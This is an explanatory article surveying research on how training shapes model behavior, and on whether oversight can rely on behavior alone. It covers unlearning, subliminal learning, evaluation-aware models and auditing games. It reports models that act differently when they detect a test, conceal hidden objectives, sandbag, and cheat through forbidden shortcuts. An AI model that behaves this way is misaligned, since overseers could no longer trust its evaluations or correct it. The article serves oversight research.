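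*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts doubt on how robust emergent misalignment is. In its experiments, a few good examples at first seemed to remove the harmful behavior almost immediately and permanently, but this depended largely on the lengths of the responses in the data. After the researchers equalized the lengths without changing the meaning, models could switch back and forth between harmful and harmless behavior. A policy's apparent stability can therefore come from a superficial feature of the data set.

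### Starting points that look the same

If the starting model matters, even two *checkpoints* (copies of a model saved at different stages of training) from the same pretraining run might learn different policies from the same examples. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared checkpoints of OLMo3. Its developers have released many checkpoints along with the training data.

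In one test, the model sees addition and subtraction problems whose correct answers are 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a problem that breaks the pattern. After the answers 1, 2 and 3, for example, the next problem might be 68 − 60, where following the pattern gives 4 and doing the arithmetic gives 8. The 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo3 got 81% right after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion. Its performance on standard tests was stable throughout.

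Wen and colleagues fine-tuned a series of checkpoints on the same insecure code. Some became more likely to choose harmful answers to unrelated questions, while others became slightly less likely.

They then picked two checkpoints that had done especially well and especially badly on their tests, and gave both the same further training. They measured resistance to attacks in which someone writes the opening words of a harmful answer for the model to continue. They also measured scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, after training in mathematics:

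| Checkpoint | Resistance to attack | GPQA score |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 trillion tokens | 53% | 36.3% |
| 4.9 trillion tokens | 21% | 29.8% |

The checkpoint with more pretraining did worse on both. Wen and colleagues chose these two checkpoints for their differences, so they aren't typical, but they show that checkpoints with about the same loss and standard test scores aren't necessarily interchangeable.

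Random noise in training doesn't seem to cause the swings. A single further training step left the results almost unchanged, and averaging five checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them. Wen and colleagues suspect that simple pattern-matching and more general computations compete for limited space in the network, and that recent data determine which dominates. In a small test, they continued pretraining one checkpoint on data selected to encourage one kind of computation or the other. Both selections made the model's behavior more stable, but in opposite directions.

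### When later training overrides earlier documents

Training a model on examples of good behavior before fine-tuning doesn't always have a lasting effect. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an experiment with a model about the size of o4-mini. One copy was trained on 230,000 fictional scenarios in which AI systems behaved well, another on the same number in which they behaved badly, and a third on neither. All three were then trained to reason about mathematics, code and other problems, without any safety training.

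The copies differed in the expected order on multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents. On a range of chat tests, the first two mostly scored similarly. On tests of the copies as agents, the average differences among all three were not significant. On one chat test, the copy that had read about bad behavior did better than the one that had read about good behavior. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document might make safety issues more noticeable to the model.

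The documents came from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which found that training on text about well-behaved AI systems could reduce misaligned behavior. But in the same paper, all four models became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful data sets, whatever kind of AI behavior their earlier training text described.

Baines and colleagues tested the limits more systematically, using an invented world in which an AI clerk assigns trading crews to sea voyages. One set of documents described clerks who follow a charter, which gives priority to crews with the fewest recent voyages and never mentions cost. Another described clerks who maximize profit by choosing the cheapest crew. The researchers trained separate copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model, on one set or the other. They then trained both versions on the same 8,192 assignments, in which the charter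 and the profit motive always led to the same choice.

When the two motives later conflicted, the first copy followed the charter 90% of the time, and the second maximized profit 92% of the time. Baines and colleagues then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favor the opposite motive. After this change, the first copy followed the charter 13% of the time, and the second maximized profit 46% of the time.

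The other 8,028 examples can't counteract this change, because both motives fit them perfectly. A model that always follows the charter would get 98% of the assignments right, and one that always maximizes profit would get 100%. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of CoinRun levels helped the agent learn the intended goal for the same reason. In real fine-tuning data, though, a few carelessly written examples might favor a motive that nobody intended.

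The four studies of earlier documents differ in several ways:

| Study | What the documents described | Later training | Effect in new situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | The model's own spec and the reasons for it | Conversations that follow the spec | Far fewer harmful actions |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution, with stories about admirable AI systems | Conversations, then reinforcement learning on harmful requests | Improvement that lasted through training |
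| OpenAI | Fictional AI systems that behave well or badly | Reasoning, with no safety training | No consistent difference |
| Baines and colleagues | Clerks who follow a charter or maximize profit | Assignments that fit both motives, some with 2% that favor the other | Large, but mostly lost with the 2% |

In the first two studies, the later training gave the model examples of the behavior described in the documents. OpenAI's later training didn't, and some of the examples Baines and colleagues used contradicted that behavior. This suggests that documents work best alongside examples of the same behavior. But the studies also used different models, documents and tests, so comparing them can't show which difference matters most. Baines and colleagues add that AI companies may have better methods than the published ones.

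The type of later training also matters. The gap in charter-following between a smaller model that had read about the charter and one that hadn't was 34% after fine-tuning on ambiguous assignments, but only 8% after reinforcement learning on the same kind of assignments without written reasoning. When Baines and colleagues allowed written reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

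Documents describing a rule were also a weak substitute for examples of it. In another experiment, the examples required only five of the charter's seven rules. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time if it had read about them and 19% if it hadn't. Baines and colleagues invented a programming language, "Python 4", and gave models examples of four of its unusual rules. GLM-4.5-Air's use of those four rules rose from 76% to 91%, while its use of four others that it had only read about fell from 75% to 50%.

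The results of Li and colleagues' email tests were less fragile than those from the trading world. Baines and colleagues repeated the email tests with Qwen2.5-32B and replaced some of the good examples with bad ones. With 2% bad examples, the rate of harmful action rose from 6% to 31%, still much lower than the 65% for a model that hadn't read the documents. With 20% bad examples, the rate reached 67%, the same as for the original model.

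Baines and colleagues also asked the copies of the trading model that had read the charter to talk about it. The copy with 2% contrary examples could state the rules and endorsed the charter about as often as the copy without them. An evaluator who relied on these conversations would treat the two copies as equivalent, even though one follows the charter 90% of the time and the other 13%.

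## Models with the same behavior and different internals

The two copies of the trading model talked about the charter in the same way, but a test with real assignments could still distinguish them. No such test exists for two models that give the same outputs on essentially every input, but they can still respond differently to changes such as further training.

A model with only two weights is enough to show this. It computes

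output = u × v × x

for an input x. Model A has u = 1 and v = 0, and model B has u = 0.1 and v = 0, so both output 0 for every x. Now train both to output 1 when x = 1. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to how much a small change in it would reduce the error. A change in v affects A's output ten times as much as B's, because A's u is ten times as large. With a step size of 0.1, v rises to 0.1 in A and to 0.01 in B. A then outputs 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 and B outputs 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, so A has moved 100 times as far toward the target.

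Treating A and B as the same model is harmless when describing what they output now, but not when estimating how quickly someone could train either one to output something else.

### Matching a model that never learned Korean

Developers face the second question when they try to remove a dangerous ability, such as knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. This is called unlearning. Most unlearning methods train the model's outputs, and the best they could hope for is a model that behaves exactly as if it had never learned the ability. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether that would be enough:

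1. They trained a language model with 100 million parameters, the *reference model*, on 2 billion tokens of text, half English and half Korean. They trained an *oracle* of the same design on 1 billion tokens of English only.
2. They trained the reference model to give the same next-token probabilities as the oracle, on both English and Korean text. They did the same with a copy that started from random weights.
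3. They fine-tuned all three models on Korean for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens. They repeated this with ten different step sizes and looked at the fastest relearning that any of them produced.

The reference model relearned Korean quickly, while the copy that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle. The reference model was also faster at each step size.

The arithmetic version used models with 300 million parameters. The reference model learned addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and the oracle learned only addition and subtraction. After the same matching procedure, Lee and colleagues trained the models on multiplication and division. Again, of the three models, only the one that had previously learned these operations picked them up quickly.

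The two matched models had the same design, teacher and matching data and differed only in their starting weights, so something in the reference model's weights must have survived the matching. Lee and colleagues conclude that the reference model kept latent capabilities, and that training on outputs is probably not enough to permanently remove an ability. Models A and B suggest one way this could happen. Once v is zero, u has no effect on the output, so matching outputs doesn't require changing it. The experiment doesn't show which weights preserved the model's Korean.

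### What near-zero divergence leaves open

Lee and colleagues measured how well the models matched by Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a single prediction, this is

D = Σ p(y) ln[p(y)/q(y)], summed over all tokens y,

where p is the oracle's probability for a token and q is the other model's. D is zero only if all the probabilities agree. If the oracle gives each of two tokens 50% and the other model gives them 60% and 40%, D is about 0.02. In both experiments, the average divergence on the matching data fell toward zero.

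As with reward models, a small average error can hide rare exceptions. A model could match the oracle almost perfectly on average and still behave very differently after some unusual phrase.

But Korean made up half of the matching text, so the reference model had learned to predict it as badly as the oracle did. More tests of its Korean would have found little. Even perfect agreement on every possible input would not determine how fast a model relearns, just as it doesn't for models A and B.

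### Removing the ability as well as the behavior

The slow learning of the random copy suggests that distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, could make unlearning harder to reverse. Lee and colleagues first suppressed an ability with a standard unlearning method, then trained a new model with random initial weights to imitate the suppressed one. With all three unlearning methods they tried, the ability was harder to retrain in the new model than in the suppressed one, and sometimes almost as hard as in a model that had never seen the unwanted data.

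The result depends on how well the first step works. In the arithmetic setting, one method left the model with 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division. Another left it with 62% and 6.8%, and distillation then gave less protection.

Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also proposed a cheaper method called UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs). It partly damages the suppressed model and then repairs it by distillation. The damage replaces each weight with

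(1 − α) × old weight + α × β × noise,

where α sets how much of the old model to erase and β sets the strength of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 and a noise value of −0.2 give 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.188. A larger α makes relearning slower but the repair more expensive. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It used 60–80% of the computation and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires someone to label all of it.

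Those figures come from the small language and arithmetic models. Lee and colleagues also applied UNDO to a model with 2 billion parameters and tested it on WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge. UNDO slowed relearning, but the model's score on a broad knowledge test fell by 4.88% on average. Some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model too little, because the repair used only 0.015% as much data as the original pretraining.

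*Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) compares unlearning methods using models that all started at about 40% accuracy on the WMDP benchmark. With further training on the hazardous subject, the models regained the knowledge at different speeds depending on the method. One method, LOCUS, generally slowed the recovery, but accuracy still rose substantially with enough training. An evaluator who looked only at the initial 40% would have treated all of these models as equally safe.

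### Two networks that draw the same skull

Nobody can check a language model on every input, but some networks are simple enough that a single image shows their entire behavior. Such a network takes a pixel's position and returns its color, so running it on every pixel produces the image. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two of these networks that produce practically the same image of a skull.

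One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images without a target image. They picked the ones they liked, and the software randomly changed the networks behind them to produce the next generation. Kumar and colleagues gave the other network the same layered design with random weights, then trained it with gradient descent to reproduce the skull pixel by pixel.

They then varied single weights in each network and redrew the image. In the evolved network, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink, but the image remained a skull. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the image and almost always broke its symmetry. Neurons in the evolved network also showed symmetric patterns in early layers, while those in the trained network showed them only in the last layer.

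Kumar and colleagues say that the evolved network has a *unified factored representation*, meaning it stores each regularity once and keeps independent features separate. The trained network has a *fractured entangled representation*, in which the same regularity exists in several disconnected pieces that interfere with other features.

Kumar and colleagues also moved many weights at once in random directions, to test whether the trained network contained the same orderly features spread over combinations of weights. The evolved network's skull image still changed in meaningful ways, and the trained network's still lost its structure. The researchers selected the paper's examples to show both networks at their best, but they also published the full set. Two other Picbreeder images gave similar results.

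This toy case shows that two networks can give the same output for every input and still respond very differently to changes in their weights. It doesn't show why, because the networks differ in the algorithm that produced them, whether there was a target, and the order of learning (Picbreeder's visitors found symmetry long before they found the skull). In an earlier study, the same kind of evolutionary algorithm produced larger and messier networks when it had a fixed target image, which is weak evidence that the target matters more than the algorithm.

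Kumar and colleagues conjecture that large models also have fractured representations, and that these make it harder for the models to generalize, create and learn. Their evidence is indirect and comes from older systems. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but got the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese wrong every time. They take this as a sign that the model uses separate procedures for the same sum, though it could also be using one procedure that fails on some words.

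GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. Kumar and colleagues point out that GPT-4 might have a single procedure for adding, or just enough separate ones to cover every case. We can't tell which from its correct answers alone, because the network trained to reproduce the skull image also gives the correct output at every pixel.

The difference between the two skull networks doesn't matter to someone who only wants to print the image, but it does to someone who wants to open the mouth by adjusting a weight. If large models are entangled, editing one to remove a harmful behavior could also disturb unrelated behaviors.

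### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model's starting weights can also affect whether it picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to that trait. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. In their main experiment, they told a language model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, such as the owl. They had it continue sequences of random numbers and discarded any output that contained anything but numbers. They then fine-tuned a copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining outputs. The student became more likely to name that animal as its favorite than a control student trained on an ordinary model's numbers.

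van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment and extended it to other preferences. Qwen2.5-7B mentioned Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers after training on numbers from a teacher that favored him, compared with 0.06% for the control. The numbers themselves gave little away. When they trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, it scored 0.53 on a scale where guessing scores 0.50.

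A small example shows how unrelated data can carry a preference. Suppose a model has two adjustable weights, a and b, which both start at 0, and produces two scores:

owl score = a
number score = a + b

Someone trains the teacher to like owls by raising a to 1, which also raises its number score to 1. The student starts from the same model the teacher did and is trained only to give a number score of 1. Gradient descent raises a and b equally until each is 0.5. The student's owl score is now 0.5, although its training data contained nothing about owls.

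A second student also has an owl score of a, but its number score is b − a. Before training, both of its scores are 0, just like the first student's. Training on the same data gives a = −0.5 and b = 0.5, so its owl score falls to −0.5. The two students behaved identically before training, but the same data moved their owl scores in opposite directions. The difference in their formulas represents different random starting weights in a real network.

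When teacher and student share their starting weights, the student's first step can't point away from the teacher's change. Let Δ be the teacher's change in weights, and let the matrix J record how much each output changes per unit change in each weight. If Δ is small, the outputs of teacher and student differ by about JΔ. A gradient step of size η that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap of this step with the teacher's change is

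Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²,

which is never negative. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so this guarantee no longer applies.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports a test with small networks in which students learned only from a teacher's "ghost" outputs, which the task doesn't use. Students that shared the teacher's starting weights reached 75% accuracy on the task. Those with different starting weights reached 10%, about the same as the 8% for students that learned nothing from the teacher.

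### How much ancestry matters

Related language models can differ in their starting weights, the order of their training data, or both. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) uses such models to test what a teacher and student need to share for subliminal learning to occur. The table shows the results for number sequences and small Pythia models. A student counts as affected if it gave the teacher's favorite animal a higher probability than every control student did.

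| Teacher and student | Affected students | Median gain among affected students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

A shared starting point is therefore not necessary, but in this setting it makes the effect much stronger. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required long training that also made the student worse at predicting ordinary text.

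Starting from the same model mattered less when the student learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead of sampled numbers, and same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. But the teacher's preference is also less hidden in this setup, because its probabilities for animal words can reveal the preference even if the text contains no animals. In a version that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, excluding animal words sharply reduced the transfer.

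Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, suggest why ancestry matters. They found that telling the teacher to love an animal has roughly the same effect as adding one fixed vector to its internal activity, and that the student learns a similar vector from the teacher's numbers. Different models represent the same animal by different vectors, so a student learns less from a different model's numbers.

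Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common shortcut that trains a small add-on instead of all of a model's weights. In their tests, the effect was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. With one add-on size, a Qwen student named wolves in 50% of its answers under the prompt it had seen in training, but in 13% without a system prompt. The original model named them in 9%.

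LoRA can't be the whole explanation, because both *Subliminal Steering* (2026) and Tang and colleagues report transfer when all weights are trained. But the effect varies a lot. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no transfer in Ministral 8B, and their Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers generated by teachers with a preference for those animals.

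A trait can also remain inside a model that doesn't show it. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built chains of ten students, each a fresh copy of the same original model trained on its predecessor's numbers. The teachers mentioned owls in every answer about animals, the first students in 56%, and the tenth in 21%. When the researchers removed the system prompt, the tenth students never mentioned owls, but their internal activity was still shifted in the teachers' direction on every question. Adding one of these students' shifts to the original model made it mention owls, even without the system prompt. Two of the three chains started from teachers chosen for producing many usable number sequences, so the rates of decline may not be typical.

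A student model can pick up a teacher's preference without seeing the teacher's output. In Kim and Choi (2026), *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, students wrote invented syllables or numbers, and a judge model with a favorite animal scored the results. Preferences passed from judge to student in 17 of 46 valid experiments. The effects were small. In one experiment with otters and beavers, the judge's preference changed the relative likelihood of the two names by about 5%. The researchers detected no transfer when the judge came from a different family of models.

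A content filter treats numbers from the teacher model with a preference for owls like ordinary numbers. This is harmless when checking whether the text mentions owls, but predicting what the text will teach a particular student model also requires knowing which model produced it and how closely that model is related to the student.

### Internal differences that don't matter

Many internal differences are harmless. For example, a network can compute the absolute value of x by adding the outputs of two neurons, one that outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, and another that outputs −x if x is negative and 0 otherwise. Swapping the neurons along with their connections changes the list of weights but not the function the network computes. A layer of ten neurons can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, and an overseer doesn't need to distinguish between them.

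Swapping neurons doesn't affect learning either, because gradient descent updates each neuron the same way regardless of its position. If Lee and colleagues had renumbered the neurons of their matched reference model, it would have relearned Korean just as quickly. A renumbered student would also pick up the same preference for owls.

But the numbering matters when developers combine networks by averaging their weights, as Wen and colleagues did with their checkpoints. The two neurons in the example multiply their input by 1 and −1. In the swapped copy, these weights are −1 and 1. Averaging the two networks makes both weights 0, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every x.

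Rescaling the weights also leaves the outputs unchanged. For neurons of this type, we can multiply the incoming weight by 10 and divide the outgoing weight by 10. However, the same training step then changes the output by a different amount. Suppose a neuron has incoming and outgoing weights of 1, its input is 1, and its output is too low by 1. A gradient step of size 0.001 raises the output by about 0.002. With weights of 10 and 0.1, the same step raises it by about 0.1, or 50 times as much.

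| What someone does to the network | Do renumbered copies still match? | Do rescaled copies still match? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Deletes the corresponding neuron in each copy | Yes | Yes |
| Trains both by gradient descent | Yes | No |
| Averages each copy with the original | No | No |

The skull experiment includes a less artificial case. The evolved network had connections that skipped layers, so Kumar and colleagues first converted it into an ordinary layered network that performs exactly the same computation. The conversion changed what a network of that design can learn, since gradient descent from random weights could train the layered design to draw the skull but not the original design.

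Anyone who claims that two models are equivalent should therefore state which changes the claim covers. Let T be a set of possible changes to a model, including no change. Models m and n are equivalent under T if t(m) and t(n) give the same outputs for every t in T. This definition resembles congruence, except that it considers changes to the model instead of larger systems around it. Adding changes to T can split an equivalence class but never enlarge it.

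Thomas (2025) notes in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* that different internal mechanisms can give the same results in every experiment on observable quantities, and so proposes models whose mechanisms people can intervene on directly. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) examines the popular idea that networks represent concepts as directions in their internal activity. It describes this idea as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

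The right choice of T depends on who can change the model. If a company offers a model only through a chat window and never retrains it, T might include only leaving the model unchanged. If the company publishes the weights, T has to include fine-tuning by strangers, and no test can cover every way they might do it. Lee and colleagues' main relearning tests stopped after 500 steps, but someone who had downloaded the model could train it for longer.

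## Whether oversight should judge behavior alone

A developer who keeps a model's weights secret and never retrains it has little reason to care how it would respond to fine-tuning. Only its behavior remains to worry about. Some researchers conclude that overseers should judge AI systems by behavior alone, whatever happens inside them. Their argument has two premises:

1. An AI system can cause harm only through its behavior.
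2. Two systems that give the same outputs for every input, in every context, cause the same harm.

If overseers only need to know how much harm a system will cause, they never need to distinguish between two systems that always behave the same way, because both will cause the same amount.

The second premise holds only while nobody changes the systems, as the model that quickly relearned Korean shows. The argument also concerns a system's complete behavior, but an evaluator sees only part of that behavior.

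### Verdicts that depend on the encoding

In *Reframing inner alignment*, davidad (2022) gives the strongest form of the behaviorist argument. He proposes defining a score J(π) for whole policies, which counts what a policy would do even in situations that training never samples, and then finding a policy whose score is close to the best possible. A dangerous deceptive policy must do something bad in some situation, and J penalizes that action, so nobody has to detect the deception itself.

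Looking for bad motives could also be a poor test of safety. davidad imagines a well-meaning system that removes the oxygen from the atmosphere because it forgot that people need it. Conversely, a perfect simulation of a decent person would contain many goals that nobody specified but might still be safe.

His main objection is that a detector of bad internals isn't robust if it gives different verdicts on policies with identical outputs. Let c(π) be the detector's verdict and d(π,π′) a measure of how much two policies differ in behavior. A common definition of robustness requires some constant L such that

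|c(π) − c(π′)| ≤ L × d(π,π′).

When two policies behave identically, d is zero, so they must get the same verdict. A detector that flags one and passes the other breaks this rule for every L.

The flaw matters most when developers use the detector to guide training. A rule that rejects any formula containing a square would reject x² − 1 and accept (x − 1)(x + 1), which is the same function. Likewise, training that keeps changing a network until it passes the detector might produce the same dangerous policy in another form.

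davidad does accept some uses of internal structure. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute how a network's output responds to small changes, works through the network's internals but gives equivalent networks equivalent answers. An overseer could also search for hidden goals that would explain a policy's behavior, without favoring explanations that resemble the network's actual wiring.

### When an imperfect detector helps

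In the comments on davidad's post, the researcher Erik Jenner agreed that a perfect detector would have to treat equivalent policies alike, but argued that an imperfect one could still help. Suppose 60% of training runs would produce a deceptive policy, and a detector catches 90% of those without ever flagging a good policy. If the developer discards every flagged policy and starts again from scratch, the chance of ending up with a deceptive one is

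0.06 / (0.06 + 0.40) ≈ 13%.

If the developer instead keeps adjusting each flagged policy until it passes, the adjustments might change only the encoding of every deceptive policy, and the chance would stay at 60%. Jenner thought it plausible that the other encodings are either similar enough for the detector to catch or too complex for training to find. davidad expected the search to find encodings that the detector misses. Neither offered measurements, and the answer may vary between networks and training methods.

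davidad expects the behavioral score, J, to be extremely hard to compute, and proposes proving bounds on it instead. Another commenter, TurnTrout, thought it extremely probable that some policies could do harm and still receive an acceptable J score. davidad classed this as a failure to define J properly, which moves the problem to the definition of J without making it easier to solve.

Computing J also requires a model of the world. Jenner pointed out that a policy could do well in the model but cause a disaster in reality if it could tell the two apart. davidad replied that a small gap between model and reality should add only a small risk. For example, if no event's probability differs between the two by more than one percentage point, the chance of disaster can't be more than one point higher than predicted. But the one-point limit has to hold for whole trajectories, over which small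 errors accumulate. If the model rules out an accident that really has a 0.01% chance at each step, then over 10,000 steps the accident happens at least once with probability 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

### Internals as evidence about untested behavior

A more moderate view keeps much of behaviorism but makes an exception for deception. No obvious experiment shows whether a system "truly cares" about people or only imitates caring, so researchers might do better to discuss reward functions, value functions and the behavior they produce. But a system that pursues a hidden goal needs some way to score outcomes by that goal, and researchers may be able to find the part that does this and test it separately.

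Suppose the controller of the chemical plant's valve behaves well in every test, but engineers look inside it and find that the component that evaluates outcomes scores a leak above a safe result. They have learned something about how the controller might behave in situations they didn't test. They can only learn this way if the controller has such a component. In the behavioral selection model, for instance, a motive need not correspond to any separate part of the network.

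Internal evidence can be useful even without a component like that. Suppose 10% of models that pass a behavioral test are *conditional*, meaning that they behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. An internal measurement gives a warning for 80% of conditional models and 5% of the others. After a warning, the probability that a model is conditional is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 64%.

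Without a warning, it is about 2%. More behavioral tests of the same kind would leave it at 10%, because both kinds of model pass them.

This reply accepts both of the behaviorist's premises. Harm still comes only through behavior, and internals matter because they help predict unobserved behavior.

### What 3,000 clean tests show

Random testing does give a guarantee, but a limited one. If a model fails with probability p on each use, the chance that it passes n independent random tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 3,000, this chance is 5% when

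(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.1%.

If a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.1%, because a model with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all. At a million uses a day, a 0.1% failure rate means 1,000 failures a day. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the evaluator would need about three million tests without a failure.

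The bound also covers only situations drawn from the same distribution as the tests. Suppose one request in ten million contains a phrase that makes the model fail. Ordinary users would trigger a failure about once every ten days, and 3,000 random tests would almost certainly miss the phrase. But someone who learned the phrase could make the model fail on every request.

Evaluators can often find failures faster by choosing difficult cases instead of random ones. If they find none, however, they can't use the formula, which applies only when the tests are a random sample of real use.

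### Models that can recognize a test

Even a test with realistic requests may contain clues that it is a test. Santos-Grueiro calls a system evaluation-aware if its behavior depends on any signal z that is correlated with testing. The signal could be an unusual prompt format, and the system doesn't have to understand what it means. The system's policy is then π(a|h,z), where h is the interaction history and a is the response.

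Santos-Grueiro's theorem has three assumptions:

- The evaluator observes behavior on only a finite set of histories.
- The possible systems include some whose responses depend on z.
- Two of the possible systems respond identically on every tested history and differently on some others.

No behavioral test with that set of histories can then tell those two systems apart. In the proof, the probability of each possible record is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's messages and the system's responses. Every factor is the same for both systems, so each record has the same probability under both.

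The conclusion depends mostly on the third assumption, which already stipulates that the systems match wherever the evaluator looks. The second explains why they might match in testing but differ in use. A system that responds to z can answer the same request differently in the two settings, so repeating realistic requests under test conditions won't reveal the difference.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that have to cross a grid containing lava. In tests, visible guardrails always surround the bridge. In deployment they are there only half the time. One agent always avoids the lava, while another takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. Over 100,000 episodes in each setting, they failed at these rates:

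| Agent | Tests | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Always avoids lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Takes shortcuts without guardrails | 0.008% | 48.381% |

In tests, one agent failed nine times and the other eight. Anyone who chose by test results alone would have slightly preferred the second agent, even though it fails in almost half of real episodes.

The theorem does not imply that testing is useless or that well-behaved systems are deceptive, and Santos-Grueiro claims neither. It also doesn't show how common conditional systems are. He trained a small language model to behave differently depending on whether it was told it was being evaluated, which shows that such models can exist but not that ordinary training produces them. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that a model's developer can hide behavior that no efficient test of its outputs would reveal.

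### How much a clue can hide

The less a system's observations reveal about whether it is being tested or deployed, the less its behavior can differ between the two settings. Suppose the settings are equally likely, and let I be the information the observations carry about the setting, measured with natural logarithms. Santos-Grueiro proves that the probability of any kind of response can differ between the settings by at most √(2I).

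Suppose the only clue is a formatting quirk that appears in 55% of tests and 45% of real uses. Then I is about 0.005 and the bound is 10 percentage points. A system that behaves well only when it sees the quirk would misbehave in 55% of real uses and 45% of tests, so evaluators would soon notice. But by combining 100 independent clues of this strength, a system could guess correctly about 84% of the time whether it was being tested.

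Developers can therefore try to remove the clues that a model is being evaluated, or make them harder for the model to use. Santos-Grueiro's *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) takes the second approach, training models so that a simple probe of their internal activity can no longer easily detect whether they are being evaluated. In three constructed cases, this reduced failures that depended on whether the model was being tested, without measurably reducing its usefulness. In one of these cases, the model flattered certain users' scientific opinions.

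The results varied between models. In some cases the bad behavior disappeared even though the probe could still detect the clue, and in others it disappeared and came back as the training pressure increased. Santos-Grueiro concludes that the method makes conditional behavior harder for a model to maintain but can't guarantee that it is gone, and he recommends combining behavioral tests with internal ones.

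### Evidence from current models

A model doesn't always look better when it is aware of being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real tasks at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about what a test was measuring.

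Telling the agents they were being evaluated did not significantly change their success rate. Telling them what the test measured improved their performance, and giving them a false purpose made it worse. An evaluator who assumed the agents behaved the same way in tests as in real situations would have underestimated their safety.

A small experiment with a newer model points the other way. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. One added sentence told them that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior:

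| Model | Cheating without the sentence | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming benchmark with exploitable flaws, though it rarely did so in most of the environments designed to catch cheating. peralice calls the results very tentative because they came from a couple of days' work and one sentence in one environment.

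The two studies may be compatible. peralice's sentence announced a test and also said that the test measured behavior, and Hsu and Arnesen found that information about a test's purpose is what changes the results. Either way, the size and even the direction of the gap can vary between models, so evaluators can't correct for it with a fixed adjustment.

### Audits with more than a chat window

If two systems match on one set of observations, an overseer can look for others on which they differ. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) lists three sources of evidence for auditing a model: its training data, conversations with it, and its weights or internal activity.

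Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in 2025. They trained a language model to exploit errors in the reward models used in its training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. Three teams had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only query the model, and failed. Because only one team had restricted access, the difference might partly reflect the teams' skills. But Jordan Taylor and colleagues ran another game that year, in which access to inputs and outputs alone was also not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

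Games with human teams are hard to repeat, because people can't forget the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI investigator in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as inventing citations or subtly favoring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and got one extra tool at a time. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

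| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text instead of a chat, with varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Predicting what a user would write, with varied prompts | 53.2% |
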